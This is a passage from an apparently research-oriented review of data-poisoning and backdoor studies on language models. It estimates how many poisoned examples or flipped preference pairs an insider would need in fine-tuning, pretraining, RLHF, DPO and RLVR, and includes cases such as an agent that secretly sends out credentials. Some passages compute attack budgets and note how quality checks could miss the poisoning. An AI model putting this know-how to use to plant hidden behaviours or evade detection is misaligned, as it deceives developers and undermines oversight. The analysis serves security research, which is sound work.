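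As with Pythia, training aimed at the behavior removed most of it much faster. In two GPT-3.5-turbo models poisoned with 90 and 180 examples, fine-tuning on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 the success rate was below 30 percent. So a correction aimed at the right behavior can take about as few examples as the attack.

### Fifty examples or a thousand

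Two later studies also found that the count matters more than the share, but at very different levels.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples taught the models only to reply with the single word "Sure" when a trigger followed a harmful request. None contained a harmful answer, so a check that looks only for harmful answers would be unlikely to find them.

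The models began to say "Sure" to almost every triggered request somewhere between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. Above about 50, they went on to give harmful content in 60 to 80 percent of cases. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful content in less than 15 percent of cases. The size of the training set or the model did not change the threshold much.

GPT-3.5-turbo learned to agree after about the same number of poisoned examples, but its replies ended there, so almost none of them were harmful. Tan and colleagues think its safety training had separated agreeing from answering. When they removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to agree reliably, and the small Llama gave harmful answers only about 20 percent of the time.

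In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run commands on a user's computer. Once the system date reached a certain year, their backdoor made the agent send the user's credentials to an outside address without mentioning it, while still carrying out the user's request correctly. A separate program that inspected each command caught this every time. The attacker in the study trains and publishes the model, and so controls the whole process.

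They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. Each run used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent sent the credentials on at least 90 percent of triggered requests, which happened in 63 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

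The share of poison in the data was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor took hold. It took hold in 22 of the 48 runs with 25 to 35 percent poison, but in only 6 of the 17 runs with 35 to 45 percent. Still, this is weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues have that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned examples, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The researchers also say their results cover only one model size and one kind of attack.

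The clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 agents with a working backdoor sent the credentials on at most 2 percent of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. A company's main fine-tuning set would contain far more clean data than an insider's poisoned examples, so this limit would matter mainly in a small, separate fine-tuning run. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean data of the same kind can even strengthen a backdoor.

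### Why the thresholds differ

The table puts the main results side by side. The clean-data figures are approximate.

| Study | Model | Behavior on the trigger | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | T5, 3 and 11 billion parameters | Judge negative text as positive | 20 to 400 | 5,000 | Up to nearly 100% |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion | Comply with harmful requests | 100 | 900 | 96% (one model) |
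| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Passed 80% in this range |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion | Agree, then give harmful content | Above 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 60 to 80% |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Agree, then give harmful content | Above 50 | 1,000 to 2,500 | Agreed nearly 100%, harmful content near 0% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Secretly send credentials | Below 750 | 795 to 3,181 | No run reached 90% |
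| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Secretly send credentials | 3,181 | 3,181 | 99.6% |

The threshold is about 50 poisoned examples in Tan and colleagues' study and 750 to 1,000 in the agent study, or 15 to 20 times as many. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Tan and colleagues looked for the point where the success rate levels off, which for harmful content was at 60 to 80 percent. Those backdoors would all fail the agent study's 90 percent standard.

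The agent study also judged each run separately, while the other two studies reported the median of several runs. In one condition, with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached 23.1, 88.6, 99.6 and 99.7 percent. Only two of these runs meet the 90 percent rule, but the median of all four is about 94 percent, which does. The choice of standard can therefore change a threshold a lot, though it seems unlikely to change it from 1,000 to 50.

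The behavior itself probably explains more. The Llama models could already write harmful text but had been trained not to, so the poisoned examples only had to teach them to write it when a trigger appeared. The agent had to learn to add a specific command, which it would never otherwise run, to the correct one when a date contained a particular year. Its clean training examples also contained dates, so it had to learn which dates mattered. Each poisoned conversation also matched a clean one except for the date and the added command with its result, so most of its text taught the model nothing about the backdoor.

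The pretraining experiments support the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues found that amounts of poison large enough to make a model produce gibberish barely instilled a harmful agent behavior. Lamerton and Roger used a training set of 60,237 conversations to instill a secret loyalty, which is even harder to specify, though a smaller set might have been enough.

The training settings are harder to judge. The agent study used a learning rate four times that of Souly and colleagues' main Llama runs, and trained for two epochs instead of one. Both differences should have reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. But the agent study also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the learning rates are not directly comparable.

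*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that reran some earlier attacks, found that LoRA could not effectively implant an agent backdoor in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and that doing so required training all the weights. In the same tests, Qwen models were less susceptible than Llama models at low poison rates. Pallakonda and colleagues used LoRA on a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, so their threshold might be lower with another method or model family.

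Teaching the simple behavior and the agent behavior to the same model with the same settings would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody appears to have done this. Until someone does, 50 and 1,000 poisoned examples are better read as results for two particular setups than as the ends of a range that covers every case.

This matters to an insider, who has to choose a number before the run starts. If they plan for 50 examples and need 1,000, the attack fails. Choosing 2,000 would make success more likely but not certain, as the run that reached only 23.1 percent shows. Its training loss, the error measure that engineers watch during a run, was almost the same as in the runs that succeeded, so an insider, or a colleague who suspected an attack, would have to test the finished model with the trigger to learn whether it had worked.

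### Larger models and larger datasets

All the models of known size in these experiments are small by current standards. The largest is a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, and none of the newer open models has more than 8 billion. GPT-3.5-turbo is a commercial model of undisclosed size, but it is several generations old. No published experiment, including those from 2026, appears to have measured how many poisoned examples are needed when fine-tuning a frontier-scale model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same problem for pretraining.

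The evidence on model size is mixed. Wan and colleagues found larger models easier to poison, and Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and others that reached the same conclusion. Tan and colleagues found the same threshold at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The agent backdoor also worked in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the researchers did not look for the smallest number of poisoned examples that would work in that model.

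Safety training may matter as much as model size. GPT-3.5-turbo went no further than "Sure," which suggests that a well-trained model can resist an attack that works on a weaker one. But Souly and colleagues got the same model to comply with harmful requests by using poisoned examples that contained harmful answers. Safety training would not create this resistance to a behavior it does not address, such as switching languages.

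Souly and colleagues tested datasets of up to 100,000 examples, while the Olmo 3 procedure uses 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, 21 times as many. If their Llama formula held at that size, the attacker would need only one or two more poisoned examples. Even 1,000 poisoned examples would make up just 0.05 percent of the larger set. But this formula is no more certain than the Pythia one, and the clean data in their German experiment was much less varied than a company's would be.

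The experiments on chat models also resemble only some of the training runs an insider might tamper with. Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues further fine-tuned models that had already finished post-training, which is close to making a late update or a specialized version of a product. In a company's main fine-tuning run, the model would be learning to refuse harmful requests while it trained on the poison, and preference training and reinforcement learning would normally follow. Hu and colleagues found that those two later stages had little effect on an agent backdoor from pretraining, but none of the fine-tuning counts in the table comes from a model that then went through the remaining post-training stages on clean data.

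## Why would the number of examples matter more than their share of the data?

In pretraining and in fine-tuning, extra clean data did little to protect models against simple backdoors. This is probably because an example mostly changes the parts of a model that it uses. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they do little to change what the model has learned about it. A toy model illustrates how this works and when it stops working, though its constants do not come from any experiment.

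### A learner with two weights

Suppose a model has only to decide whether to show some unwanted behavior, and has two weights for doing so. The ordinary weight, w, counts on every input. The trigger weight, v, counts only when the trigger is present. The probability of the behavior is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + v·t))

where t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Statisticians call this logistic regression. Let w start at −5 and v at 0, which makes the behavior equally unlikely (0.7 percent) with and without the trigger.

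Each training example moves the weights in proportion to the model's error on it. If y is 1 for an example that shows the behavior and 0 for one that does not, then

change in w = η(y − p)

change in v = η(y − p)·t

where η is the learning rate, set to 0.5 here. On a clean example t is 0, so v does not move at all, whatever the model predicted. Poisoned examples always push v up, and nothing pushes it down.

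A poisoned example also raises the ordinary weight w, because w contributed to its prediction. Slightly fewer than 120 clean examples then bring w back to −5. So if less than about 1 percent of the data is poisoned, w stays roughly where it was, and the chance of the behavior on triggered inputs depends only on the number of poisoned examples, whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten million. That chance is 7 percent after five poisoned examples, 38 percent after ten, 52 percent after twelve and 80 percent after twenty.

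Holding w at −5 is a simplification. Clean examples keep lowering it, but more and more slowly, because the error they correct keeps shrinking. In this model, 1,000 clean examples would lower w from −5 to about −6.5, and 100,000 would lower it to about −10.8. An attacker would need about nine more poisoned examples after the 100,000 clean ones than after the 1,000. The number needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of clean data, which is slow enough to look constant in most experiments. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama runs grows even more slowly, by about three examples over the same range.

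### When forgetting brings the share back

Real models also forget some of what they learn. The German backdoor, for example, faded slowly under clean pretraining. Suppose the trigger weight shrinks by one part in 100,000 with every clean example, and an attacker spreads 250 poisoned examples evenly through the data. The last column gives the probability that a triggered input produces the behavior late in training, just before the model sees the next poisoned example.

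| Clean examples | Clean examples between poisoned ones | Trigger weight lost in between | Probability with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400 | 0.4% | 94% |
| 1 million | 4,000 | 4% | 57% |
| 10 million | 40,000 | 33% | 2% |

The probability of the behavior can stay above 50 percent only if the model loses less than about 5 percent of the trigger weight between one poisoned example and the next, which here means a gap of at most about 4,900 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples determines the outcome while the gaps are short compared with the time the model takes to forget. Once the gaps are long, the outcome depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the attacker has to add poison in proportion to the data. With 2,500 poisoned examples among 10 million clean ones, the probability returns to 57 percent. If the model forgot ten times more slowly, the maximum gap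 would be ten times as long.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), an older study of models that learn to match related items such as a picture and its caption, seems to show such a boundary. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well on datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, it worked on datasets of up to a million but weakened at two and three million. The attack therefore worked when 0.0075 percent of the data was poisoned and was weakening at about 0.004 percent. If the boundary depends on the poisoned share, an attack with 300 examples would start to fail somewhere between four and eight million, but the experiment stopped at three million.

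Souly and colleagues saw no such weakening in language models as the pretraining corpus grew about 22-fold. We can't use the toy model to estimate how much larger the corpus could get before any weakening appeared, because that depends on how fast a frontier model forgets, and nobody has published a measurement of that rate.

### A behavior without a trigger

Without a trigger, the attacker wants the model to show the behavior on ordinary inputs, so poisoned and clean examples have the same kind of input and both change w. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, the average upward pull on w is ε(1 − p) and the average downward pull is (1 − ε)p. These balance when p = ε, so a model trained for long enough shows the behavior about as often as it appears in the data, or in about 0.1 percent of answers if 0.1 percent of the data is poisoned. The same 250 poisoned examples would produce the behavior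 in about 0.25 percent of answers if the dataset held 100,000 examples, and in about 0.0025 percent if it held 10 million.

Many targets fall between having a unique trigger and having none. The cue may be a phrase or topic that also appears in some of the clean data, and only those clean examples counteract the poison. The best fit is then the poisoned share *of the examples that contain the cue*. For 250 poisoned examples among 10 million clean ones, that share is as follows.

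| How often the cue occurs in clean data | Clean examples with the cue | Probability when the cue appears |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Approaches 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| Always (no trigger) | 10 million | 0.0025% |

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) uses a more general analysis and reaches a result compatible with the constant-count view. Its bounds on a poisoned model's error depend clearly on the poisoned share of the data, but they also depend on how far the trigger moves an input away from the clean data. A larger distance makes the attack more successful, and a trigger string that no clean document contains is an extreme case.

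The number of examples needed should therefore stay roughly constant as the training data grows for behaviors tied to a rare trigger, but not for a general tilt in the model's behavior. The evidence for a constant number with rare triggers is fairly good, at least for simple behaviors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. There is less evidence on general tilts, and the most direct test, by Clarke and colleagues, is small.

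Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. Such training tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, and another model judged 19 to 25 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers to such questions to be misaligned. When the researchers added 30,000 ordinary instruction examples, the figure fell to between 3.4 and 6.4 percent. The original model scored 4.8 percent, so diluting the risky advice with clean data had removed the effect.

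They then attached a trigger to the same 1,500 examples and kept the same clean data. With the trigger, 49 to 54 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 3.3 to 5.4 percent without it, as the toy model predicts. However, the trigger was a system prompt telling the assistant to be malicious, which may have caused some of the misalignment. A made-up tag with no clear meaning also produced misaligned answers 39 to 44 percent of the time despite the 30,000 clean examples, but that test used 6,000 poisoned examples. Each of these results rests on two to four runs of one model.

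The company-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues fits less well, because a hundred times more poison less than doubled the bias. If the effect simply followed the poison's share of the data, the difference would have been far larger. Perhaps few clean documents compare the two companies, so even a little poison outweighs them. The study set the amount of poison as a percentage, so its results cannot separate the effect of count from that of share. The calculation suggests that an insider would need much less data to create a bias on an obscure subject than on a popular one, but no pretraining experiment has tested this directly.

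### Poison that works only in company

In the toy model, clean data either weakens a backdoor or has no effect on it, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where a backdoor requires clean data. They call the effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. None of the lists contained a word of German. A model can pick up traits from such data if it shares its starting weights with the model that wrote the data, a phenomenon called subliminal learning. But a model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model gave German answers to 72 percent of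 everyday questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that did not.

Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the same 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture received still produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4 percent of the time. The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. After training on 600 examples that gave outdated bird names to Michael, the model answered him in a nineteenth-century manner about 8 percent of the time. Adding 20,000 examples that gave current bird names to other users raised this to 72 percent. A small classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 500 mislabeled images carrying a white patch, made the same error on 9.8 percent of patched digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 clean images raised that to 60.5 percent.

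The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so either could account for the hidden German. Training prefers the smallest adjustment that fits, and it is easier to tie the trait to the task, which the model represents strongly, than to a single name. The trait then stays out of sight in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean lists for other users show that the task is not the cause, which leaves the name. Their regression model puts this into a formula:

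L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that the model ties to the trigger, and nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. q measures how closely the clean data resembles the poison, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data that matches it in everything but the trigger. The constant a describes how strongly training resists a change to the task weight, and c describes the same for the trigger weight. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3 percent without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

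L cannot exceed 1 / (1 + c/nₚ), no matter how much clean data the model trains on. This limit rises with the number of poisoned examples, from 25 percent for 500 to 77 percent for 5,000. The amount of clean data determines how close the model comes to the limit.

The experiments also show a minimum count. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones produced some German and 400 produced none. Because 500 was close to the minimum, adding clean data reduced the effect. The best rates in two runs with 500 poisoned lists were 10 and 24 percent with 25,000 clean lists, and 0 and 2 percent with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rates stayed between 42 and 62 percent even as the number of clean lists rose to 400,000. This resembles the contrast between 75 and 300 images.

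The trouble with the 500 lists began when batches contained fewer than one of them on average. The regression model has no batches, so it cannot be used to explain this. The pattern does not seem to be a general rule, since the 250 gibberish documents worked in pretraining even though nearly all batches would have contained none. Perhaps when a trait never appears openly in the data, the effect of each example is too weak to last through long gaps between examples.

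Unrelated clean data did not have the same effect. When general instruction examples replaced the number lists, the German rate stayed at zero. A developer's main training set is so varied that it probably contains some contrast for many kinds of poison, but how much is hard to say. The refusals in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment supplied this kind of contrast, which may partly explain the low counts they found. Clarke and colleagues used constructed data and two small open models, and tested neither pretraining nor full fine-tuning of larger models. They conclude that anyone who judges a batch of data in isolation can underestimate its effect in the full mixture.

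### Larger models learn from fewer examples

So far the toy model has used a fixed learning rate. If a model learned twice as much from each example, six poisoned examples would have the same effect as twelve. Larger models do appear to learn more from each example. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behavior from minimal exposure significantly faster. The models date from 2024, but their sizes extend well past the 13 billion parameters of the largest pretraining experiment on poison counts.

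This makes the constant count harder to interpret, because Souly and colleagues increased the data and the model size together in their main comparison. The larger models' faster learning may have hidden some dilution, though the runs that gave the same model more clean data are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. If both effects are real, a larger model trained on more data would need no more poisoned examples than a small one, and possibly fewer.

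### Damage to general quality does follow the share

A backdoor is one thing that poison does to a model. It also makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage depends on the poison rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with varying amounts of gibberish or French text following a trigger. They compared each one's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned twin. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

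Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poison rate. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

That surprised them, because simple theory gives a = 2. A fully trained model is at the point where the error on clean data is lowest. The slope there is zero, so the error grows with the square of the distance the model moves away. A little poison moves the model a distance proportional to ε, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage.

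Halder and colleagues get other exponents from a simplified regression problem in which rare examples carry much of the information. When there is little clean data for each feature, one poisoned example can dominate the feature it touches. With ample clean data, each feature receives many clean and poisoned examples, which dilutes the poison everywhere. For one setting of the model, the exponent is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. A rare trigger resembles a feature with no clean data, which may be why clean data doesn't dilute the poison's effect on the trigger as it does the effect on general quality.

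If an insider has a fixed number of poisoned examples, the loss of general quality should therefore shrink as the training set grows, while a simple backdoor stays about as strong. Ordinary quality measurements would then be less likely to reveal the poisoning in a larger run. This is a long extrapolation, though. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, and they warn that their law need not hold at very small rates. Extending their result from a regression problem to real language models also rests on assumptions that they leave for future work.

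## How small a change to preference data or a reward model is enough?

In supervised fine-tuning, a poisoned example contains the answer the insider wants the model to give. Preference data usually works less directly, because the pairs train a reward model and its scores then train the assistant. Tampered pairs therefore have to change the reward model enough for its scores to change the assistant. An insider who can change the scoring directly doesn't need to poison any pairs.

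### From a mark to a behavior

A reward model r takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, the score. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. If a person preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the reward model's probability for that choice is

P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

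L = −log P

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If a harmless answer scores 2 and a harmful one scores 1, the gap of 1 gives the harmless answer a probability of 73 percent. Training on a correct pair then widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and training on a reversed pair narrows it in proportion to 0.73. A reversed pair therefore has almost three times the effect of a correct one, but in a large dataset the correct pairs outnumber it and have a larger combined effect. If the reversed pair also contains a trigger that no correct pair contains, no correct pair counteracts what the model learns about the trigger, as in the two-weight learner above.

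In the second round, reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the assistant to raise

average r(x, y) − β·KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the assistant in training and π₀ is a copy from before this stage. KL measures how much the two differ, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. A simpler method is best-of-N, in which the assistant generates N answers to each prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score.

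An insider who poisoned the pairs doesn't write any of the answers in this second round, so the training can only strengthen answers that the assistant already gives occasionally. With best-of-32, an answer that the assistant writes once in 100 attempts will appear at least once for about 27 percent of prompts. If the assistant writes it once in 10,000 attempts, that drops to 0.3 percent, and the reward model can almost never favor it.

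Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model, trains the assistant with the loss

L = −log σ(β·log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β·log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant writes answer y to prompt x. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of this stage, and these take the place of the reward model's scores. The text of a poisoned answer goes straight into the assistant's training, so a change has only one step to survive.

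### The scorer is easier to spoil than the assistant

Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran the standard early experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They took about 42,500 pairs of answers that Anthropic had published, in which crowd workers had marked the more harmless answer. In a random subset, they added a trigger to the prompt and moved the mark to the other answer. They trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this data, then used the smaller one to train assistants of both sizes with PPO.

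Most amounts were reported as percentages, which the table converts into pairs. The accuracy figures are for the 7-billion-parameter reward model on prompts with the trigger. Accuracy below 50 percent means the reward model scores the harmful answer higher more often than not.

| Reversed pairs | Share of the data | Reward model's accuracy with the trigger | Enough to change the final assistant? |
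|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.3% | No |
| 212 | 0.5% | 42.5% | No |
| 425 | 1% | 42.3% | No |
| 1,276 | 3% | 38.2% | Only with a second pass of PPO |
| 1,701 | 4% | 30.4% | No |
| 2,127 | 5% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 4,253 | 10% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Spoiling the reward model took 212 pairs, and changing the assistant took about ten times as many. On prompts without the trigger, the reward model's accuracy stayed at 74 to 75 percent throughout, as good as the clean model's. The 13-billion-parameter models gave much the same results.

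Rando and Tramèr suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback resists this kind of poisoning because it already has to cope with noisy labels, since human annotators often disagree. They also think the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used to train the assistant, because two passes at 3 percent worked less well than one pass at 5 percent. The two passes used more poisoned prompts in total (2,552 against 2,127), but only 1,276 different ones. Because the size of the clean dataset never changed, the number of distinct poisoned pairs could explain the result just as well as their share.

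The attacker in the experiment was an annotator, who would have to deliberately mislabel about 2,000 pairs without anyone checking. The experiment also used the same prompts in both rounds of training, so the trigger was sure to appear in the second. An employee who prepares the datasets could arrange both the false labels and the repeated prompts more easily than an annotator.

### Making an assistant praise a company

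A year later, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make an assistant mention a particular company or group favorably or unfavorably, with no trigger. They chose six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs to a public dataset of 43,835 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6 percent) and 3,500 to another public dataset of 348,718 pairs based on Reddit votes (1 percent). They also added the poisoned answers to the supervised fine-tuning data. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the assistant had 11 billion, and the assistant went through three rounds of best-of-32.

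An attack counted as successful if at least 10 percent of the final assistant's answers mentioned the name in the intended tone and the share was rising. By that standard, 18 of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset worked. With the Anthropic data and a favorable tone, all six assistants praised their target in more than 99 percent of answers. Unfavorable tones were much harder to produce, and five of those twelve attempts finished at 3 percent or less.

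The differences between names show how much the second round of training, reinforcement learning, matters. All the attacks on the Reddit data used the same 3,500 pairs, but after the favorable attacks, the share of answers praising the target ranged from 6 percent (Coca-Cola) to almost 100 percent (Antifa, the anti-fascist movement). The poisoned reward model for Coca-Cola worked, scoring the answer that praised the company higher in 94 percent of comparisons. But before reinforcement learning, the assistant praised Coca-Cola in only 3 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for Antifa. Every attack where that starting share was above 5.3 percent succeeded.

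The study tested its smaller sets of 1,000 to 2,000 added pairs only on the reward model and did not train assistants with them. It therefore does not show, as is sometimes claimed, that this many pairs are enough to make an assistant promote a name. With 1,000 added pairs in the Anthropic data, or 2,000 in the Reddit data, the reward model gave higher scores to answers containing the name at least 98 percent of the time, but its scores barely depended on whether the mention was kind or hostile.

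### Longer answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, only reversed marks and added no text. Their aim was to make a 7-billion-parameter assistant write longer answers, which cost users more. They reversed 5 percent of the marks in a set of 330,000 pairs, or about 16,500. The finished assistant wrote a longer answer than its clean twin to 73 percent of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. (If the poison had no effect on length, one would expect the figure to be somewhere near half.)

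When the researchers reversed 16,500 marks at random among the pairs where the longer answer had lost, the figure was only 57 percent, and the assistant's harmful answers rose from 7 to 14 percent. The better result depended on searching the whole dataset for the most useful pairs. Wang and colleagues list the need for access to the whole dataset as a limitation of their study because an annotator would not normally have it, though an employee who maintains the dataset would.

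Reversing the same number of marks had a far stronger effect on a different habit. When the researchers did this to favor exclamation marks, the share of the assistant's answers containing them rose from 2 percent to 76 percent. The behavior the attacker wants seems to matter at least as much here as the number of pairs.

### Is it easier without a reward model?

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) reports that, in tests, attacks on PPO needed at least 4 percent of the preference pairs to be poisoned, while 0.5 percent could be enough for DPO if the attacker chose the pairs well. In a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's, that would be about 1,700 pairs for PPO and 210 for DPO. One would expect DPO to need fewer, because it trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

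In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap in the same direction. They poisoned 1 or 10 percent of the same Anthropic harmlessness data, about 425 or 4,250 pairs, and limited the poison to violent requests. The table shows how often Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, gave harmful answers to triggered requests when the trigger was a fixed string.

| Poisoned pairs | DPO | PPO |
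|---|---|---|
| About 425 | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| About 4,250 | 68.0% | 70.1% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's finding that 425 pairs had no effect on an assistant trained with PPO. The later study used different models, a narrower class of requests and a different test of harm, with GPT-4.1 judging each answer. Its models were also not very safe to start with, giving harmful answers to 12 to 28 percent of ordinary test prompts. The narrower target may explain part of the difference, because Rando and Tramèr's own backdoor worked with about 1,280 pairs when they poisoned only conversations about murder. Whatever the explanation, 5 percent is not a fixed threshold for PPO.

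Dutta and colleagues focused mainly on a broader trigger, an angry tone in the user's message. After training on about 425 pairs containing many different angry phrases, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72 percent of violent requests that came with angry phrases it had not seen in training. A model trained on the fixed string did so 48 percent of the time, although its poisoned data had nothing to do with anger. Weak safety training therefore probably explains part of the 72 percent, and the poison explains the rest.

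### A constant count, or only an assumption?

Nobody appears to have repeated Souly and colleagues' experiment with preference data, keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed while adding clean ones, and followed the effect through to the finished assistant. Rando and Tramèr, Wang and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues all varied the percentage of poisoned data in a dataset of fixed size, so the count and the share rose together. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark that covered 21 models, reported a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the strength of the effect, which also leaves open whether the count or the share matters.

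*Best-of-Venom* comes closest to testing this. In one set of runs, Baumgärtner and colleagues added the same mixture of 2,000 poisoned pairs to each of their datasets, though the Reddit data is eight times larger. They then measured how often the reward model preferred a poisoned answer to the best original one.

| Dataset | Clean pairs | Without poison | With 2,000 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
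| Anthropic helpfulness data | 43,835 | 22% | 88% |
| Reddit votes | 348,718 | 65% | 79% |

The poison moved the reward model much further on the smaller dataset, as one would expect if clean data dilutes the poison. This is only weak evidence, because the two datasets differ in other ways, including the length of the answers and who judged them. The attack also had no trigger, and the toy model predicts dilution in that case because every clean pair affects how the reward model treats answers that do or don't mention the company.

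Theory also supports this. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower limits on the number of preference pairs an attacker must add to bring the trained model close to a target behavior. Whether training uses a reward model or DPO, the limits depend on the number of clean pairs already in the set. But the target covers the model's behavior on all inputs, so the result has little bearing on attacks that use a rare trigger. The proofs also assume a much simpler model than a frontier model and an attacker who knows the whole setup.

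However, Nika and colleagues find that the further the target is from the model's starting behavior, the more strongly DPO tends to hold the model near that behavior, compared with the two-step method. If this also happens in real language models, DPO would be the easier method for making a small change and perhaps the harder one for a large change.

Whether an attack requires a fixed share of the preference data or a fixed number of pairs makes a large but not decisive difference to an insider. If Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent is the right measure, the insider needs to alter about 7,500 of the 150,000 preference pairs in the Olmo 3 procedure, or 18,600 of the 371,767 for OLMo 2 1B. If the count of about 2,100 pairs is what matters, the shares fall to 1.4 and 0.6 percent. A program could reverse the labels on any of these numbers of pairs in seconds, so a higher requirement mostly gives colleagues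 more changes to notice.

### Automatic graders

Much recent reinforcement learning replaces preference data with a checking program that follows fixed rules, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An attacker can still poison this training through its prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the checker alone and changed only some of the prompts, so that the model tended to earn its reward by complying with harmful requests.

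Researchers added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science problems, and trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models complied with 9 to 25 percent of harmful requests that carried the trigger before training, and 60 to 76 percent afterwards. Their answers to harmful requests without the trigger stayed about as safe as those of models trained on clean problems alone, and their scores on ordinary tasks did not suffer.

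This study does come close to showing that the number of poisoned prompts needed stays constant as clean data grows. Compared with training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone, adding thousands of clean problems changed the success rate by less than four percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and task, and the rate rose slightly in 14 of them. The researchers report the same pattern when they varied the amount of clean data and held the poison constant. But the largest set they describe has 13,000 examples, and these clean problems contain nothing that contradicts the trigger, so they were unlikely to weaken it much.

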